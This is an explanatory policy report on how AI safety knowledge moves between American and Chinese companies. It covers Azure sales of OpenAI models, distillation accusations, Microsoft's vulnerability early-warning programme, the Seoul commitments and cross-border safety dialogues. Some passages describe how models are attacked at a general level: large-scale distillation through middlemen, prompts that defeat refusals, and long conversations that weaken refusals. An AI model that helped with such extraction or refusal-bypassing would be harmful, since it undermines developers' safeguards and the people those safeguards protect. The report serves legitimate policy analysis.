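OpenAI blocks most Chinese companies from using its models directly. Microsoft has the right to sell the same models through Azure and does not apply the same restrictions, according to *ByteDance nears $500m Azure deal for OpenAI models, The Information reports* (2026).

ByteDance has generally been Microsoft's biggest AI customer in recent years. In June, it was on track to spend more than $1 billion a year on Microsoft's AI and cloud services, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Makes Big AI Inroads in China by Selling OpenAI Models* (2026). Other Chinese customers include Tencent, the payments company Ant Group and the delivery company Meituan. In November, ByteDance was in advanced talks to spend roughly $500 million more, mainly on OpenAI's models, according to The Information's *Microsoft Nears $500 Million Deal to Sell AI to ByteDance,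 Irking OpenAI*. The contracts are private, so outsiders know the rough sums but not what Microsoft forbids ByteDance to do with the models.

Helping Chinese companies operate abroad had become Microsoft's largest China-linked business by the mid-2020s, according to the Reuters article carried by The Standard, though still small by the company's global standards. Analysts doubted that the AI part would last. It depends on suppliers such as OpenAI, and Chinese models such as Kimi are becoming competitive at a much lower price.

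Chinese companies can currently buy access to American models more easily than to American chips. The week the ByteDance talks became public, banks paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips that ByteDance was going to use in Malaysia. The new US licence rule for data centres had just taken effect.

Microsoft sells ByteDance, a competitor in AI, access to OpenAI's models, although its own Beijing researchers could not join the teams that tried GPT-4 before its release. The two policies are compatible because access to a released model reveals much less. A customer gets answers to its questions, but not the weights, the training methods or the results of OpenAI's pre-release tests. An early tester may also see the model before OpenAI has finished the safeguards.

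The Azure sales are therefore poor evidence that an American company would let a Chinese one test an unreleased model, but they show that Chinese companies can already test many released ones. If the contract allowed it, a safety team at Tencent could use Azure to look for dangerous answers in an OpenAI model and report them to OpenAI.

### The dispute over distillation

OpenAI has complained to Microsoft in recent months that Chinese companies are distilling its models, according to the same report on the ByteDance talks. The report contains no accusation that ByteDance has done so.

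In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people with alleged links to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security. Early in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling their models on a large scale. The White House took up the complaint that April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The State Department then named the same three companies in a cable, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*.

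The most detailed accusation came in September, in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The three US security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of using millions of requests to extract billions of tokens (the pieces of words that language models process) from American models. They accepted that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but objected to its scale and to companies using middlemen to get around geographic limits and terms of use. They called distillation the core of these companies' AI development and thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* pointed out that knowing about the campaigns is different from directing them. A Chinese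 embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development.

The agencies were in a good position to collect evidence, but some of their details are inconsistent. They wrote that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Three of those models, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, months after DeepSeek released the first versions of V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions, but then their dates are wrong. Their list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anybody download, so Moonshot would not have needed a middleman to use it. These errors don't refute the main accusation, which several American companies have made independently, but they make the list weak evidence of which models each company distilled.

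None of the four Azure customers that Bloomberg named is among the six accused companies, though Alibaba owns about a third of Ant Group. The agencies listed cloud providers among the routes the six companies used, so OpenAI's worry about Azure is reasonable. But nobody has publicly shown that a large Azure customer distilled OpenAI's models.

The dispute makes safety testing harder because a distiller and a safety tester can look alike. Both may open a new account, send thousands of unusual questions at once, and try to get a model to reveal its reasoning. The agencies advised American companies to watch for such behaviour and to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers. If OpenAI did this to a Chinese safety team, the team would report wrong results without knowing it. The Next Web noted that the agencies also suggested telling legitimate researchers about the practice, but a company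 can do that only if it knows who they are. Similarly, if an American company shared a set of test questions with its model's graded answers, another company could use them to check its own model, but could also train on them.

### American companies use Chinese models

Knowledge also travels from China to the United States, and in one respect Chinese developers share more than their American competitors do. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot let anyone download the weights of many of their best models. American researchers can therefore study how these models work internally and remove their safeguards to test what they can do, without asking permission or meeting anyone from the company. Chinese researchers can't do the same with the leading models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

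Congress treats the spread of these models mainly as a danger. In April 2026, two House committees began investigating American companies that build products on them, including Anysphere, maker of the programming tool Cursor. They published their findings in November in the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), whose full title accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models. The committees looked at where the models come from, how their makers trained them, and whether American companies have to choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

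Two days earlier, the committee on China had asked Microsoft about selling OpenAI's models to ByteDance. So some members of Congress object to AI trade in both directions. None of this was about safety research, but an American company that adopted a Chinese developer's safety tools would have to expect similar questions.

### Early warnings about flaws in Microsoft's software

Private reports of model flaws have a close precedent in software security. Microsoft releases most of its security fixes on the second Tuesday of each month. Attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, then attack customers who have not installed the fix yet. Microsoft started the Microsoft Active Protections Program in October 2008 to reduce this danger. Under the programme, Microsoft tells vetted security firms about flaws before the fixes come out, so that their antivirus software and intrusion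 detectors can recognise attacks from the first day. In 2010 it extended the programme to flaws in Adobe's products (Microsoft, 2010).

Members sign non-disclosure agreements and promise not to take part in offensive attacks. Microsoft's published rules require them to send feedback 10 days after each monthly release. After 30 days, they must report which flaws they built protections against and include data from those protections. Microsoft can suspend or expel members that do not meet the programme's requirements.

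Chinese firms took part for well over a decade, despite at least one serious breach. In 2012, after confidential data from the programme leaked, Microsoft expelled Hangzhou DPTech for breaking its non-disclosure agreement, as it announced in *MAPP update taking action to decrease risk of information disclosure*. Other Chinese firms stayed in. In 2021 Microsoft investigated whether another leak had helped Chinese hackers break into Exchange email servers around the world. A commentator at Security Conversations urged the company to consider suspending the whole programme. Concerns extended beyond Chinese firms, as the US government had just sanctioned a long-standing Russian member, Positive Technologies, for helping Russian intelligence with hacking.

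The 2025 cut followed attacks on SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. The flaws they exploited affected only customers who ran SharePoint on their own servers, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025). *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (Paganini, 2025) reports that attackers had begun exploiting two flaws by 7 July, the day before Microsoft disclosed them. Microsoft's first fixes were incomplete, and by the time it finished them on 21 July, attackers were hijacking servers in large numbers. They hijacked more than 400 in all. Microsoft identified three groups of attackers based in China and linked two of them to the Chinese state.

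Dustin Childs, who works on software flaws at the security company Trend Micro, was sure that somebody had leaked the details. The timing supports him, but it does not show that the leak came from a member of Microsoft's programme, let alone a Chinese one. A Vietnamese researcher had demonstrated an attack on SharePoint at a hacking contest in Berlin that May, so other people also knew about the problem. Microsoft investigated whether details had leaked from the programme but does not seem to have published a finding.

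That July, Microsoft stopped giving members in countries "where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments" proof-of-concept code, a small working program that shows how to exploit a flaw. These members now get a general written description instead. The change became public on 20 August through Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025).

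Microsoft also restricts them to the programme's entry tier. Before the change, Microsoft gave entry-level members information 24 hours before the monthly release, while Paganini says the usual notice is two weeks. A Chinese firm that had been in a higher tier may therefore have lost most of its notice as well as the code, while one already in the entry tier would mainly have lost the code.

The limit depends on a country's laws, so Chinese firms that had never leaked anything lost access too. Since September 2021, China has required makers of software and network equipment to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Whether a Chinese antivirus company must report flaws in other companies' products is less clear, but the ministry has shown that it expects to hear about them. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business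 found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program that a large part of the internet relied on, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry suspended a security partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry too.

The Chinese rules could also affect reports of flaws in AI models. They forbid giving details of an unpublished flaw to any foreign organisation except the product's maker. If an AI model counts as a product under the rules, a Chinese company that found a way past Claude's safeguards could tell Anthropic but not OpenAI or Google, even if their models had the same weakness. And if an American company privately warned Alibaba about a flaw in its Qwen models, Alibaba might have to tell the ministry within two days. It is unsettled whether a prompt that defeats a model's refusals counts as a "flaw" under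 the rules.

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes the American companies Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, announced an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. The forum had no Chinese members.

### The promises made in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary promises about their most capable models. Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed, and so did one Chinese company, Zhipu AI. Four more companies joined later, two of them Chinese.

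| Chinese signatory | When it signed | Position since then |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu AI, now Z.AI | At the summit | On the US Entity List since January 2025; accused of distillation in September 2026 |
| MiniMax | Later | Accused of distillation in September 2026 |
| 01.AI | Later | Stopped training the largest models in early 2025 |

Kai-Fu Lee, the first head of the Beijing lab, founded 01.AI. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which make some of China's most widely used models, did not sign.

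Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework was to set out how the company would assess severe risks, at what point it would consider a risk intolerable, and what it would do if it could not keep a model below that point. Companies could leave out details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, but they were to share those with "trusted actors", such as their home governments, as appropriate.

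The signatories therefore promised each other very little. They agreed to "work toward information sharing" but did not say what they would share or with whom. If Zhipu had kept every promise, it would have given OpenAI a public document and might have given the Chinese government the confidential details.

By the end of 2025, the evaluation group METR counted 12 companies with published safety frameworks, none of them Chinese. A California law has required the largest developers to publish such frameworks since January 2026. In China, 17 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a separate set of safety commitments through an industry association in December 2024. These commitments show that companies in the two countries are willing to make similar promises, but they did not create a channel between the companies.

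Private exchange with Zhipu, the first Chinese company to sign, is also harder because of its listing. An American signatory can read anything Zhipu publishes, but it would need a US licence to send Zhipu an unpublished report that is subject to the export rules.

### Safety dialogues and the lab's alumni

Two former senior researchers from the lab take part in the best-known talks between Chinese and Western AI scientists, the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Ya-Qin Zhang, the lab's second head, convened the first meeting in England in October 2023 with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, all leading computer scientists. Zhang Hongjiang, who led the lab's multimedia group, took part in the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024. He was the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which helped organise that meeting.

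The participants in Beijing agreed on "red lines" for AI systems. For example, a system should not copy or improve itself without human approval, and it should not help people build weapons of mass destruction. Later meetings in Venice and Shanghai produced statements on verification and on keeping AI under human control. These are agreements between individuals about what to worry about, and they do not bind any company. They contain no test results or unpublished methods.

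Most of the signatories are academics or policy experts, but company staff have sometimes joined them. Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, signed the Beijing statement. American companies were better represented at a conference in Singapore in April 2025, where researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI met academics from Chinese institutions such as Tsinghua University. The conference produced the Singapore Consensus, which lists research priorities and argues that competitors can gain from sharing some kinds of safety research.

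The lab's part in these dialogues is indirect. Both alumni left Microsoft years before the meetings began, and they attended as heads of Chinese research institutes. But the lab gave them long experience of working with Americans, and probably no other employer gave so many senior Chinese AI scientists that experience so early.

### Which subjects could rivals share at low risk?

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines how far joint work in an area could advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. It concludes that verification and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation. Verification means ways of checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power was used to train it. Shared protocols include common procedures for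 assessing a model's risks.

Verification is useful because rivals do not trust each other. Two companies that want to check each other's promises both need a method that works, and neither gains much if the other's copy is faulty. Test protocols are also low-risk to share, because a document can describe how to test whether a model helps with biological weapons without including the questions, which are much riskier to share.

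*Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), by Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues including Jeffrey Ding, compares more than 40 government and company documents from the two countries in their original languages. It finds considerable overlap in concerns about the reliability of AI systems and the transparency of algorithms. Companies could discuss these topics, but a shared concern is not always safe to work on together. Both countries worry about cyberattacks, for example, but each would be reluctant to show the other its best methods of finding software flaws.

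Neither paper tests its conclusions on companies that exchanged something. Microsoft's warning programme is better evidence because it ran for years with Chinese members and Microsoft could see what went wrong. In 2025, the company lost confidence and stopped sharing working code, but it kept sharing written descriptions. That suggests companies could divide the information on a subject by how directly the recipient could use it to cause harm. A company could warn a rival that long conversations tend to make a model less likely to refuse requests, without sharing the prompts that have this effect.
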